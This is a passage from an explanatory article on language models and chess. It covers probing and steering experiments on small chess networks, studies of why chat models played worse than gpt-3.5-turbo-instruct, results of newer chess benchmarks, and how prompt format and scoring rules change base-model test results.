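Zhang and colleagues dealt with this problem when they built Allie by putting both players' ratings in front of every game in training. They noted that using a separate symbol for each rating would work badly, because there are few games at any exact rating and a model couldn't tell from the symbols that 1500 is close to 1505. General web text, by contrast, may contain many games with no ratings, or with ratings from different websites that aren't comparable.

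A proper test would hold the moves fixed and change only the ratings. *UniMaia* used a suitable format for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, with question marks in place of the names and real values for the ratings and time limit. A tester could give the model the same positions in this format with ratings from 1000 to 2800, and then with no header. If the ratings in the header influence the model's predictions, those predictions should match strong players' moves more often as the ratings rise.

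### Reading the board from a model's activations

Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the internals of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so researchers have studied the two explanations in smaller models. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks from scratch on 16 million Lichess games. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Both learned to predict the next character in the text of the moves, without being given the rules or the players' ratings.

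The networks are strictly base models, since they had no post-training. The smaller one made legal moves 99.6 percent of the time and the larger one 99.8 percent. Against Stockfish 16 at level 0, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo, they had win rates of 46 and 64 percent, with a draw counting as half a win. In a sample of 100 games, every one differed from all the games in the training data by the tenth turn, so the networks weren't repeating whole games from memory.

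To find out whether the networks kept track of the board, Karvonen used linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads a network's activations. At each layer, the activations form a list of 512 numbers. The probe for a particular square multiplies this list by a table of weights to get 13 scores, one for an empty square and one for each of the 12 kinds of piece (six for each side). It then converts the scores into probabilities:

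P = softmax(A · W)

Here A is the list of activations, W is the table of weights, and softmax makes the results positive and scales them to add up to one. Each of the 64 squares had its own probe. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games outside the networks' training data and tested them on another 10,000.

The best probes identified the contents of a square 99.6 percent of the time for the larger network and 99.1 percent for the smaller one. The same kind of probe scored about 75 percent on networks with random weights, which means much of the board is easy to guess, but the trained networks contained far more information. A probe this simple could hardly compute the board from the moves alone.

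With 99.6 percent accuracy per square, the probes would get the whole board right in only about 77 percent of positions if errors on the 64 squares were independent. A network can often find a legal move without knowing the whole board, so a high rate of legal moves doesn't prove that it tracks every piece. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) cites earlier research in which models predicted well despite an inconsistent internal state. It therefore sets a stricter test by training models to give the complete state of the game after every move.

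A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so Karvonen tested whether editing the activations changed the network's moves. He picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the pattern for that piece, but left the text of the game alone. If the network used this pattern, its moves should now be legal with the piece missing. The share of such moves rose from 40.5 to 92 percent in the larger network. The edit was crude and also blurred the positions of other pieces, but the result shows that the pattern influences the choice of move.

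### Changing the skill signal

Karvonen then looked for information about the players. His first probe predicted White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35, with an average error of 150 Elo points. But most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900, and a probe on a random network was off by only 215. He switched to the easier task of classifying players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 percent of the time on the larger network and 69.3 percent on a random one.

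Since the training text contained no ratings, the network must have learned to estimate skill from the moves, presumably because this helps to predict the next one. The skill probe worked best at the last layer, while the board probes worked best at layer 12 of 16 in the larger network. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and some possible moves while estimating the players' skill, and that this estimate then influences which move it selects.

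He tested this by changing the estimate. He averaged the activations from 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games between weak ones, and called the result a skill vector. Adding it to the network's activations should make the network predict stronger players:

new activations = old activations + α × skill vector

The number α sets the size of the change, and a negative value lowers the predicted skill. If the change is too large, the network outputs random characters. Karvonen ran the test from the normal starting position and from positions reached by 20 random moves, with 5,000 games for each result. The table gives win rates against Stockfish level 0, which searched less deeply than in the earlier test.

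| Network and start | No change | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Random openings cut the larger network's win rate from 69.6 to 16.7 percent. Lopsided positions should favour each side equally often and pull the result towards 50 percent, so they can't explain this drop. Raising the skill signal with the skill vector brought the win rate back to 43.2 percent. By the Elo formula, the network lost about 420 points with random openings and regained about 230 with the skill vector.

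The same vector added only about 20 points from the normal start. If it simply made the network better at chess, it should have helped in both cases. It helped much more after random moves, which is what the first of Carlini's explanations predicts. The skill probe gave a similar result, classifying the players as weak in 99.4 percent of 4,000 games with random openings. (This second result is less convincing. The probe had to choose between "weak" and "strong", and it had never seen games like these.)

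The edit recovered only about half of the lost strength. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* leaves open whether the networks struggle with unfamiliar games or whether a better edit would recover more. Lopsided positions are probably not the reason, since in a separate check Stockfish level 2 won 81.2 percent of its games against level 0 both from the normal start and after 20 random moves. Carlini's two explanations may each account for part of the loss. Running the board probes after random openings would help, since a drop in their accuracy would suggest that the networks no longer represent the board accurately.

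Karvonen's result is strong evidence that a small base model can play below its ability because of what the record implies about the players. It doesn't show how much of the loss in Carlini's puzzles was due to this. A much larger model trained on general text might follow strange games better, or it might have seen too few weak games to imitate weak players well.

Further training can also change which players a model predicts. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of Karvonen's larger network, each on the moves of one grandmaster. The collections ranged from about 1,200 to 11,000 games, with an average rating of 2,817. Every copy became stronger than the original. These collections are much smaller than the 16 million games used to train the original network, so some of the improvement may come from using skills it already had to predict better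 players, though the new games could also have taught it better chess.

### Playing better than the players in the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the builders of Allie, tested whether a model trained to predict players' moves can play better than the best of those players. They trained separate 50-million-parameter chess models only on Lichess games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training text contained moves and results but no ratings.

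At a temperature of 0.001, which nearly always selects the most probable output, the first two models played at around 1500, up to 500 points stronger than anyone in their training data. This happens because a low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose each of many players finds the right move 40 percent of the time and plays each of six bad moves 10 percent of the time. A model that predicts this group perfectly assigns the right move a probability of 40 percent. It plays that move 40 percent of the time at temperature 1, but every time at temperature 0.

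The researchers proved that the low temperature is necessary in their simplified setting, where every player is equally likely to have made each move. A perfect model's probabilities are then the average of the players' probabilities:

model's probability of a move = (1/k) × (sum of the k players' probabilities of that move)

At temperature 1, the average quality of the model's moves equals the average quality of the players' moves, which can't be higher than the best player's score. The proof doesn't cover a model that gives more weight to some players than to others. According to the paper, such weighting might also let a model outperform the players.

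In Stockfish's analysis of the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the expected chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model gained most by avoiding occasional serious mistakes. This fits the large drop Acher found in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at temperature 0.8.

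A majority vote fails when the most common choice is a mistake. If 50 percent of players choose a tempting capture and 40 percent find the right move, a model at temperature 0 always plays the capture. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them, and the researchers think this is because the players' choices were too similar. They found less variety in these players' moves than in those of the weaker groups, but they could measure it only in common positions, mainly openings and endgames. They also caution that removing errors this way isn't evidence that a model can find ideas no human expert would have.

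Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the idea to written facts. They invented facts about fictional people and places, then generated paragraphs from simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts. In one test, each of 100 experts knew 20 percent of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on their paragraphs answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

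They also studied what happens when experts share the same misconceptions, so that a simple vote no longer works. The model could still outperform the experts if each wrote more often about subjects they knew well. With two experts, this requires that the one who is better on a given question also tend to be more likely to have written the text. An implausible chess record can reverse this relationship, because the players most likely to have produced it are the least likely to find the best move.

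## Why chat models played worse chess: three explanations

When Slatton announced the chess result in September 2023, he already had an explanation for the earlier failures. He thought they affected only the chat models, and wrote that the "pure completion model" could play. OpenAI had trained the chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model's weights to favour answers that people rate highly.

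But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct isn't a pure completion model in that sense. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) points out that InstructGPT, the model OpenAI likened it to, was a standard GPT model heavily fine-tuned with human feedback. If OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct similarly, then fine-tuning with human feedback doesn't always ruin a model's chess, and the chat models' poor play needs a more specific explanation.

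### What each explanation predicts

The damage explanation is that chat training weakened a skill the base model had. The format explanation is that the model still has the skill, but a request inside a chat template doesn't look enough like a game record to bring it out. The data explanation is that only some models saw enough chess in pretraining to play well.

In the mixture formula, a poor format mainly lowers the weight on chess records, while damage or a lack of chess data lowers the chance of a good move within a chess record. A better prompt would therefore help a lot if the problem is the format, but hardly at all if it is damage or a lack of data.

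| Explanation | Better prompts for a chat model | A base model and its own chat version, both continuing a game record |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Help little | The base model plays much better |
| Format | Help a lot | Both play about equally well |
| Data | Help only if the model saw enough chess | Both play well or both play badly |

More than one explanation can be true. A model that has seen plenty of chess might lose a little skill in post-training and fail to show most of the rest in a chat.

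### Thirteen models against the weakest Stockfish

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight had 13 language models play Stockfish at its lowest setting. Every model received the same prompt, which told it to act as a chess grandmaster, use standard notation and choose its next move. Dynomight restricted the open models' output to legal moves. OpenAI's models had no such restriction, so the program played a random move for them after ten failed attempts at a legal move.

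Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. Dataconomy (2024) reports that Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, lost all 50 of its games. Much larger models did little better, including Llama-3.1-70B (both the base and instruction-tuned versions), Qwen-2.5-72B and Command-R.

Fifty straight losses give only a loose upper limit on a model's strength. A player who avoided defeat in 6 percent of games would have less than a 5 percent chance of losing 50 in a row. By the Elo formula, a score of 6 percent corresponds to a rating about 480 points below the opponent's. If the weakest Stockfish played at about 1300, as Karvonen estimated for level 0 in his own tests, Llama-3.2-3B was probably below about 820. The losses don't show whether its rating was closer to 800 or 200. For OpenAI's chat models, the random moves make it hard to separate poor chess from poor formatting, since even a decent player would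 lose many games if a program sometimes chose random moves for it.

Hackaday suggested that the winner did better because instruct models are trained extensively to follow instructions. That doesn't fit the other results, since the instruction-tuned Llama played badly.

According to Rauno, Dynomight considered four explanations. The first was that large base models can play chess but instruction tuning destroys the skill. The second was that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct might have trained on more chess games, and the third was that different types of training data might compete with one another. The fourth was a difference in architecture, which is hard to check because OpenAI doesn't publish those details.

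Dynomight's results give some evidence against the damage explanation. In the other model families, the gap between base and chat models was much smaller than the one between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and OpenAI's chat models. If instruction tuning generally destroyed chess skill, the base versions of Llama and the other models should have played much better than the chat versions. Rauno had assumed that base models were now generally decent at chess and was surprised by the results.

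One reader objected that Dynomight had given base models an instruction, which is not the usual way to test them. After an instruction, a base model might assign most of its probability to more instructions or a conversation about chess. Restricting it to legal moves prevents that text, but the model may still choose among those moves differently than it would in a game record. The small gap could mean that neither version had learned much chess, or that the prompt had made the base models play worse. Giving the same base models a bare game record would help tell which.

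### The rumour of a hidden chess engine

The result was so lopsided that some readers suspected a trick. In *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, a forum thread crescit_eundo started about Dynomight's post, one commenter proposed that OpenAI had added a special case for chess to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and left it out of later models because it brought no lasting publicity. Another suspected that the model had learned to recognise a chess game and pass it to an engine.

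Several earlier findings make a hidden engine very unlikely. A chess engine chooses its move from the current position and a few other facts, such as whether a player may still castle. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved far fewer puzzles when Carlini changed only the moves leading to the puzzle positions. It also joined in a joke opening and sometimes wrote "1-0" where a move should have been. These behaviors are normal for a model that continues game records but would be strange for an engine, even a weakened one.

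Karvonen's networks show that a language model can learn chess by itself, just by predicting the text of moves. This also weakens the rumour, which depends on the idea that a language model couldn't learn to play this well without help. The networks were weaker than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but they were also far smaller than a commercial language model.

The milder suspicion, that OpenAI deliberately trained this model on more chess, is harder to dismiss. One commenter cited a software change that added chess evaluations as evidence that OpenAI cared about the result. But this suspicion is a version of the data explanation, since a model trained on extra chess games would still generate the moves itself.

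### Making a chat look like a game record

A week later, Dynomight published a second round of tests, which Willison summarised. By changing only the prompt, Dynomight got GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It helped most to include three examples, each with an input and a legal move as the expected output, and to have the model repeat all the previous moves before giving its next one. Dynomight called this repetition "regurgitation".

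Three moves can't teach a model chess, so the examples must have helped GPT-4o use a skill it already had. Repeating the game adds no information either, because all the moves are already in the prompt, but it changes the text immediately before the new move. A chat model normally starts its reply just after a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If it copies out the game first, the new move follows a game record instead, much as it would with a completion model.

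Willison describes repeating the moves as a way to help the model reconstruct the state of the board. The repetition could also help by restoring a familiar format. A tester could compare these explanations by having the model describe the position in words before it moves. If that worked as well as repeating the moves, the familiar format would matter less than the extra chance to work out where the pieces are.

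This is the clearest evidence for the format explanation, because it compares one model with itself. It also rules out the idea that post-training destroyed GPT-4o's ability to play chess. But "almost as good" compares GPT-4o with a different, older model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how well GPT-4o's own base model played, so post-training could still have lowered its rating by several hundred points.

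Another user had found something similar in ChatGPT. In *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, the prompt asks ChatGPT to play as a grandmaster and gives it the full record of the game before every move, rather than just the opponent's latest move. The post estimates that ChatGPT then played at about the level of a decent club player who can't see the board. This estimate is one person's impression of a few games, but it agrees with Dynomight's finding about repetition.

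### One chat model under many prompts

Theodore Chapman ran a larger experiment in *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024). He compared the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo, given different prompts, with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, given a game record. The positions came from about 6,000 human games on Lichess, 500 games between different levels of Stockfish, and 300 games that the GPT-3.5 models had played. Chapman picked a random point in each game, from the third turn onward, and asked for one move at temperature 1.

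He gave the chat model the game in two layouts. In one, a single user message contained the whole game so far, written as "1. e4 e5 2. Nc3", for example. In the other, the opponent's moves were user messages and the model's own moves were assistant messages, so the chat template put markers between them. The moves were the same in both, but no ordinary chess file looks like the second layout.

Chapman mainly counted illegal moves. The last column of this table is not from his post. It gives the chance of at least one illegal move in 50 moves, assuming illegal moves occur independently.

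| Model and prompt | Illegal moves | At least one in 50 moves |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as White, game record | About 0.1% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as Black, game record | About 0.25% | 12% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, best chat prompt | About 5% | 92% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, worst chat prompt | Just over 25% | Almost 100% |

The range for gpt-3.5-turbo covers only prompts that nearly always produced something written like a chess move. The model's weights stayed the same, so changing the prompt alone made illegal moves five times as common, which shows that the format matters. But even with the best chat prompt, illegal moves were at least 20 times as common as with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

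The effects of some prompt changes were hard to predict. Chapman started with a system message that described the model as a chess tutor and asked for moves at a 2000 Elo level. Removing the rating made very little difference. Adding a line after the game that asked for a move "in algebraic notation without commentary" greatly improved the results, even though the system message already made the same request. Telling the model that it was playing Black also had a large effect.

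Adding sample outputs did a lot of harm. This seems to contradict Dynomight's result, but Dynomight's examples each paired an input with a legal move. Chapman listed three unconnected outputs, and one of them, "aRxd3#", wasn't valid notation (it should be "Raxd3#"). That example could easily have encouraged the model to write bad moves, but Chapman didn't test this.

The alternating-message layout led to more illegal moves and, on average, worse legal ones. In one version, Chapman also replaced the notation with phrases such as "pawn to e4". A person who knows chess would have no trouble with either change. Chapman concluded that the model lacks the human ability to apply a skill to the same information in a new form.

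### Legal moves and good moves

Chapman also used Stockfish 16 to measure the quality of the moves. For each position, he calculated the model's "regret", which is how much worse Stockfish rated the position after the model's move than after Stockfish's own. With the best chat prompts, he couldn't confidently distinguish gpt-3.5-turbo's average regret from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's.

Illegal moves may partly explain chat models' reputation for bad chess. If one illegal move means defeat, a model that chooses reasonable moves 95 percent of the time and illegal ones 5 percent of the time will lose nearly every long game. A tester who counts only wins and losses may conclude that the model can't choose good moves, even though its main problem is keeping track of the board or the notation.

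However, there are two reasons not to treat the models as equally skilled. Regret varies greatly from one position to another, so the averages are imprecise and a real difference might not show up. Chapman also compared groups of models and prompts only on positions where none of them had made an illegal move. He acknowledged that this leaves out the positions where mistakes are most likely.

Suppose two models play equally well in 70 easy positions, but in 30 hard ones, one makes weak moves and the other makes illegal moves. If a tester removes every position with an illegal move, only the 70 easy ones remain, and the models look equally good. Chapman's result is good evidence that gpt-3.5-turbo could often choose sensible moves, but it doesn't show that it was as good as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in harder positions.

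The two models' prompts also differed, which favoured gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Its prompt had a full tournament header for a match between two grandmasters, which always listed the model's side as the winner. The chat prompts had no header. Acher's tests don't show how much a missing header matters. The listed result could have made the model less likely to end a game early by writing that the other side had won. A fairer comparison would use the same header for both models.

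### Fine-tuning on each format

Researchers often fine-tune a model on a task to find out whether it can do it. If the skill is already in the weights, a little training should make the model use it, and the wording of the prompt should stop mattering. Chapman tested this by fine-tuning gpt-3.5-turbo separately for each prompt. He used best-of-N fine-tuning, in which the model produces several answers and trains on the best of them.

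After this training, the differences between system messages largely disappeared. The models that received the game as one block made illegal moves at similar rates and often chose the same moves, which suggests that they had converged on the same way of playing. But the models that received alternating messages formed a separate group that made more illegal moves. Their legal moves also tended to be worse, though this difference was less clear.

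Chapman also compared the moves the models chose. The models trained on alternating messages agreed with the trained one-block models less often than the untrained one-block models did, so the extra training hadn't just brought the alternating-message models most of the way to the same result. Chapman interpreted this as a failure to activate the same chess skill.

None of the fine-tuned models matched gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in making legal moves. Chapman concluded that either the chat format or the chat training was limiting the model under every prompt he tried. His experiment can't separate these two causes, because outsiders couldn't give gpt-3.5-turbo a raw game record without the chat template. It also can't rule out a difference in pretraining, since OpenAI hasn't said whether the two models came from the same base model.

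Chapman originally titled his post "Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation". One reader replied that this was too strong and suggested the current title. OpenAI let customers fine-tune its models without disclosing how the process worked, and the reader suspected that it used a very small LoRA adapter. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones, which can limit how much the model changes. More training, or training all the weights, might have closed the gap between the formats.

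The same reader thought chess could be an unusual case. If GPT-3.5 had seen a huge number of games in exactly one notation, any other layout might make it play worse, just as GPT-4 does worse when writing in base64, a code for representing data as plain characters. Another reader agreed that the title was overstated, and added that small changes in a fine-tuning set-up can change the result a lot. Both objections are fair, because Chapman's experiment shows only that a large effect of format can remain after one modest round of fine-tuning, not that it always will.

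### How much chess the models saw

A difference in pretraining most likely explains why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played so much better than text-davinci-003, and the amount of chess in the training text is an obvious possibility. Acher gave both models the same kind of game record, so the prompt can't explain the gap. Both were instruction-tuned completion models, so the chat format can't explain it either.

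OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) states in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and that OpenAI included only games by players rated 1800 or higher. Willison, who drew attention to the appendix, thought this explained why no model from another developer had shown any talent for chess by November 2024.

The appendix doesn't mention gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI may well have used a similar collection of games for that model, but this is a guess. The match between the 1800 cutoff and Slatton's estimate of 1800 Elo is weak evidence that it did. The *Transcendence* experiments show that a model that always picks the most probable move can play better than the players it learned from, so we can't infer the cutoff from its rating.

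The appendix shows that training on chess data wasn't enough to guarantee strong play. GPT-4 had been trained on games by good players, yet in Acher's tests its chat version was nearly 400 Elo points weaker than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Either the chat set-up hid some of GPT-4's skill, or post-training had damaged it, or gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had been trained on many more chess games. OpenAI hasn't published how much chess data each model was trained on, which would settle the last point.

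A cutoff at 1800 might also affect which games a model handles well. Chapman mentions that gpt-3.5-turbo was much better at finding the best move in games between players rated at least 1800 on Lichess than in games between players rated below 1400. The model may have been predicting weaker play for weaker players. Games between weak players would also have been unfamiliar to it if OpenAI filtered GPT-3.5's training games as it did GPT-4's.

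*OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* provides more direct evidence about OpenAI's base models. A researcher had davinci-002 generate text at temperature 1, prompted only with the separator used between training documents, so the outputs should roughly reflect the mix of documents the model learned from. About 4 percent of them were chess games, compared with 1 percent for the smaller babbage-002.

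These are shares of documents rather than tokens, and chess records are short. If an average game took 400 tokens and other documents averaged 1,600, a collection with 4 percent chess documents would have only about 1 percent of its tokens in chess. In a very large training set, that would still be an enormous number of games. The post also warns that OpenAI might have trained these models further on a mix with more chess than the original pretraining data.

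davinci-002 could have provided a useful test, because it was a base model and apparently knew a lot of chess text. If it had played well when it continued a game record, that would have supported the view that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct got its skill from pretraining. Bad play would have shown that chess data alone doesn't produce a strong player, at least at that size. Now that OpenAI has shut the model down, outsiders can no longer run this test.

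### Chess results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent chess tests use reasoning models, which are chat models trained to write out long working before they answer. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, tested more than 50 chat and reasoning models. They argue that earlier reports of surprisingly good chess often relied on a few models, fixed game records or "idealized prompting conditions". Their test is more like a conversation with a computer program. On each turn, the model can request the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. It doesn't see the earlier moves.

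Each model first played 30 games as Black against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. A model lost if it gave invalid replies three times in a row or used up ten conversation turns without moving. The results for five of the models show how differently they failed:

| Model | Won | Drew | Lost by checkmate | Lost by breaking the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium effort) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
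| o3 (low effort) | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 90% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 90% |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost 60 percent of its games, none of them by checkmate. It won more than half of the other 40 percent and drew the rest, so its low overall score was mostly due to the format. GPT-4o, by contrast, followed the instructions but rarely checkmated a player who moved at random, and most of its games ran nearly to the limit of 100 moves per side.

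That result is remarkable because Dynomight had brought GPT-4o close to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two tests may have used slightly different versions of GPT-4o, but their set-ups differed far more. Dynomight prompted the model to write out the whole game, while *LLM CHESS* hid the earlier moves and required moves as pairs of squares, such as "e2e4". If GPT-4o's skill depended on continuing familiar game records, this format gave it almost nothing familiar to continue.

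Reasoning models did much better on average, winning 45.4 percent of their games compared with 0.7 percent for the others. Longer reasoning usually helped too. The best ones then played Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. The highest rating was 758 Elo, for o3 at low effort. This rating uses Chess.com's scale, so it isn't directly comparable with Acher's estimate of about 1750 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but the difference in scales is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 1,000 points. Games that failed because of technical errors, such as timeouts, also counted in these tests.

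Kolasani and colleagues then changed the set-up for two reasoning models. The scores are for 30 games against the random player, with a draw counting as half a win:

| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini (low effort) | o4-mini (low effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board and legal moves given at once | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board given as a line of FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Earlier moves included | 75.0% | 76.7% |
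| No list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |

FEN is a standard way to describe a chess position in one line of text. With only 30 games per score, luck could explain differences of about ten points, but it is unlikely to explain o4-mini's rise from 73.3 to over 95 percent. Adding the earlier moves made little difference to o4-mini, which suggests that it relied less than the older models did on continuing a game record, and more on working from the current position.

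Newer reasoning models are much stronger on some tests. The public leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates language models' ratings from their games against chess engines. A model must reply with a single move, gets one more chance if the move is illegal, and forfeits the game after a second illegal move. As of November 2026, the top language model was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, rated 2243. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, was rated 2178.

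The leaderboard converts these ratings to about 2130 and 2040 on the FIDE scale, which would put both models above Acher's estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. But the ratings come from only 13 and 18 games, and each has a 95 percent margin of error of about 205 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro made legal moves 99.7 percent of the time, the same rate as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in 2023. When Willison wrote in 2024, only OpenAI's models played strong chess, but the leaderboard shows that this is no longer true.

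Other recent tests found much weaker play. *ChessBench* (2026), a report that lists the chatbot Claude as its author, describes the results of leading models as novice-level. Claude Opus made legal moves 8 percent of the time, rising to 73 percent when it was given a list of them. The report attributes the weak play to the models' poor internal picture of the board. Because a chatbot is listed as the author, these claims need independent checks. The gap between 8 percent here and over 99 percent on the leaderboard is so large that it probably reflects differences in the set-up as well as differences between the models.

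Even reliable ratings can be hard to compare. According to the notes to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard, which continues the work of Kolasani and colleagues, an Elo rating from one group of players can't be compared directly with a rating from another. A claim that a language model plays at 2200 therefore means little without details of the test, the opponents and the format in which the model was given the game.

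### Which explanations survive

The format explanation has the best support. Changing the prompt alone made GPT-4o play far better and changed gpt-3.5-turbo's rate of illegal moves fivefold. But a better format only helps a model that already has the skill. The data explanation probably accounts for many of the differences between model families, such as the larger Llama and Qwen models' poor play, but nobody has published enough about their training data to confirm it.

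The strong form of the damage explanation is wrong, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well after instruction tuning and GPT-4o could still play well after chat training. Gemini's success is weaker evidence against it. A reasoning model might calculate its moves step by step without using whatever chess skill its base model had, and Gemini's developer could also have trained it on chess after pretraining.

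A milder version of this explanation remains possible, in which chat training leaves a model able to choose good moves but makes it lose track of the board more often. That would fit Chapman's finding that gpt-3.5-turbo's legal moves were about as good as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's, while its illegal moves were far more common. The finding would also fit a chat template that makes the game harder to follow.

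Tests on an open model could settle the matter if its developer released both the base and chat versions and both had been trained on plenty of chess. A tester would give each version the same games twice, once as a raw record and once inside the chat template. Suppose the base model made illegal moves 0.2 percent of the time with the raw record. If the chat version matched that rate with the raw record but made illegal moves 5 percent of the time inside the template, the format would be the cause. If its rate were 5 percent in both formats, chat training would have damaged the skill.

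## Testing a base model by question or by probability

Most of the chess comparisons changed both the model and the format. Other studies, mostly using benchmark questions, have kept the same weights and changed only the test format. They have found that the same base model can fail in one format and succeed in another.

### One question in three formats

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models, use a school science question about Earth's core as an example. The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the question format, a tester sends a prompt like this one and marks whatever the model writes next:

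```
Question: Which of these materials makes up most of Earth's core?
Answer:
```

In the lettered format, the prompt also lists the options, and the program checks which letter the model considers most probable:

```
Question: Which of these materials makes up most of Earth's core?
 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

The full-answer format, which researchers usually call cloze, uses the shorter prompt again, but the model doesn't write anything. The program puts each option after "Answer:" in turn, computes its probability, and picks the highest. With these invented numbers, a model passes only in the full-answer format:

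| Format | Probabilities | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question, at temperature 0 | Start of a list of options 30%, "iron" 8% | A list of options (wrong) |
| Lettered | A 40%, B 25%, C 20%, D 10% | A, basalt (wrong) |
| Full answer | iron 8%, magma 4%, basalt 1%, quartz 0.5% | Iron (right) |

The model fails in the question format because the words "which of these materials" suggest that a list comes next. In the lettered format, it might favour A whatever the question. If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, such a model will score 25 percent, the same as guessing.

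Letters also add a step to the task. The model has to match its answer to a symbol that stands for something different in every question, and Pan and colleagues found that small models were bad at using arbitrary labels. The full-answer format avoids this step, but it can't handle an option such as "none of the above", because the prompt doesn't include the other options. It also doesn't count the probability the model gives to other wordings of the right answer, such as "mostly iron".

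### Adjusting for the length of an answer

The full-answer format tends to favour short options. As with the best_of setting, testers often correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length, here counted in characters:

score = ln P(answer | question) / number of characters

The scores are negative, and the one closest to zero wins. The correction can help or hurt, as two invented questions show:

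| Question | Option | Probability | Logarithm | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What covers most of Earth's surface? | salt water (right) | 0.016 | −4.14 | −0.41 |
| | sand | 0.020 | −3.91 | −0.98 |
| Which country has the most people? | India (right) | 0.300 | −1.20 | −0.24 |
| | the United States of America | 0.020 | −3.91 | −0.14 |

Dividing by length moves "salt water" above a shorter word that had scored higher. But it also ranks "the United States of America" above "India", although the model gives "India" 15 times the probability. The words "of America" are easy to predict after "the United States", so they add characters without lowering the probability much.

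Another correction compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after the bare word "Answer:". This is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

score = ln P(answer | question) − ln P(answer | "Answer:")

Suppose "India" has a probability of 0.001 after the bare word and "the United States" has 0.0002. The question then makes India 300 times as likely and the United States only 100 times as likely, so India has the higher PMI. PMI is useful when the right answer is an unusual phrase. Gu and colleagues give the example "whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to write than "bathtub" whatever the question.

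A comparison of four scoring rules on 15 base models found no single best one. PMI gave every model its highest score on OpenBookQA, a science test, while dividing by the number of characters was best for every model on HellaSwag. The researchers therefore fixed one rule for each test in advance. Picking the best rule for each model afterwards would have raised scores by at most about one percentage point on average, but it would also let a tester benefit from lucky results.

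### Asking about a sentence or scoring it

A tester can also use probabilities to check a model's grammar without asking it a question. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English subject-verb agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If the tester instead quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next, the model has to understand the question as well as the grammar to answer well.

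Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two approaches on four tasks:

| Task | Test material | Direct measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a text | 384 factual sentences and 222 news extracts | Probability of the actual word |
| Choose the more plausible last word | 395 pairs, such as an archer releasing an arrow or an interview | Which word is more probable |
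| Judge one sentence at a time | 735 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | Which sentence is more probable |
| Choose the better of two sentences | The same 735 pairs | Which sentence is more probable |

For each task, they also wrote three prompts that phrased the problem as a question or an instruction. They took the news extracts from March 2023, probably after the models' training data ended, to avoid sentences the models might have memorised.

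Direct measurement nearly always did best. The exceptions included the smallest model, which predicted last words better when given an instruction. The models that scored above chance on grammar questions did better when they saw both sentences than when they judged one at a time. Answers to questions agreed less with direct measurements as the task and prompt moved further from ordinary next-word prediction.

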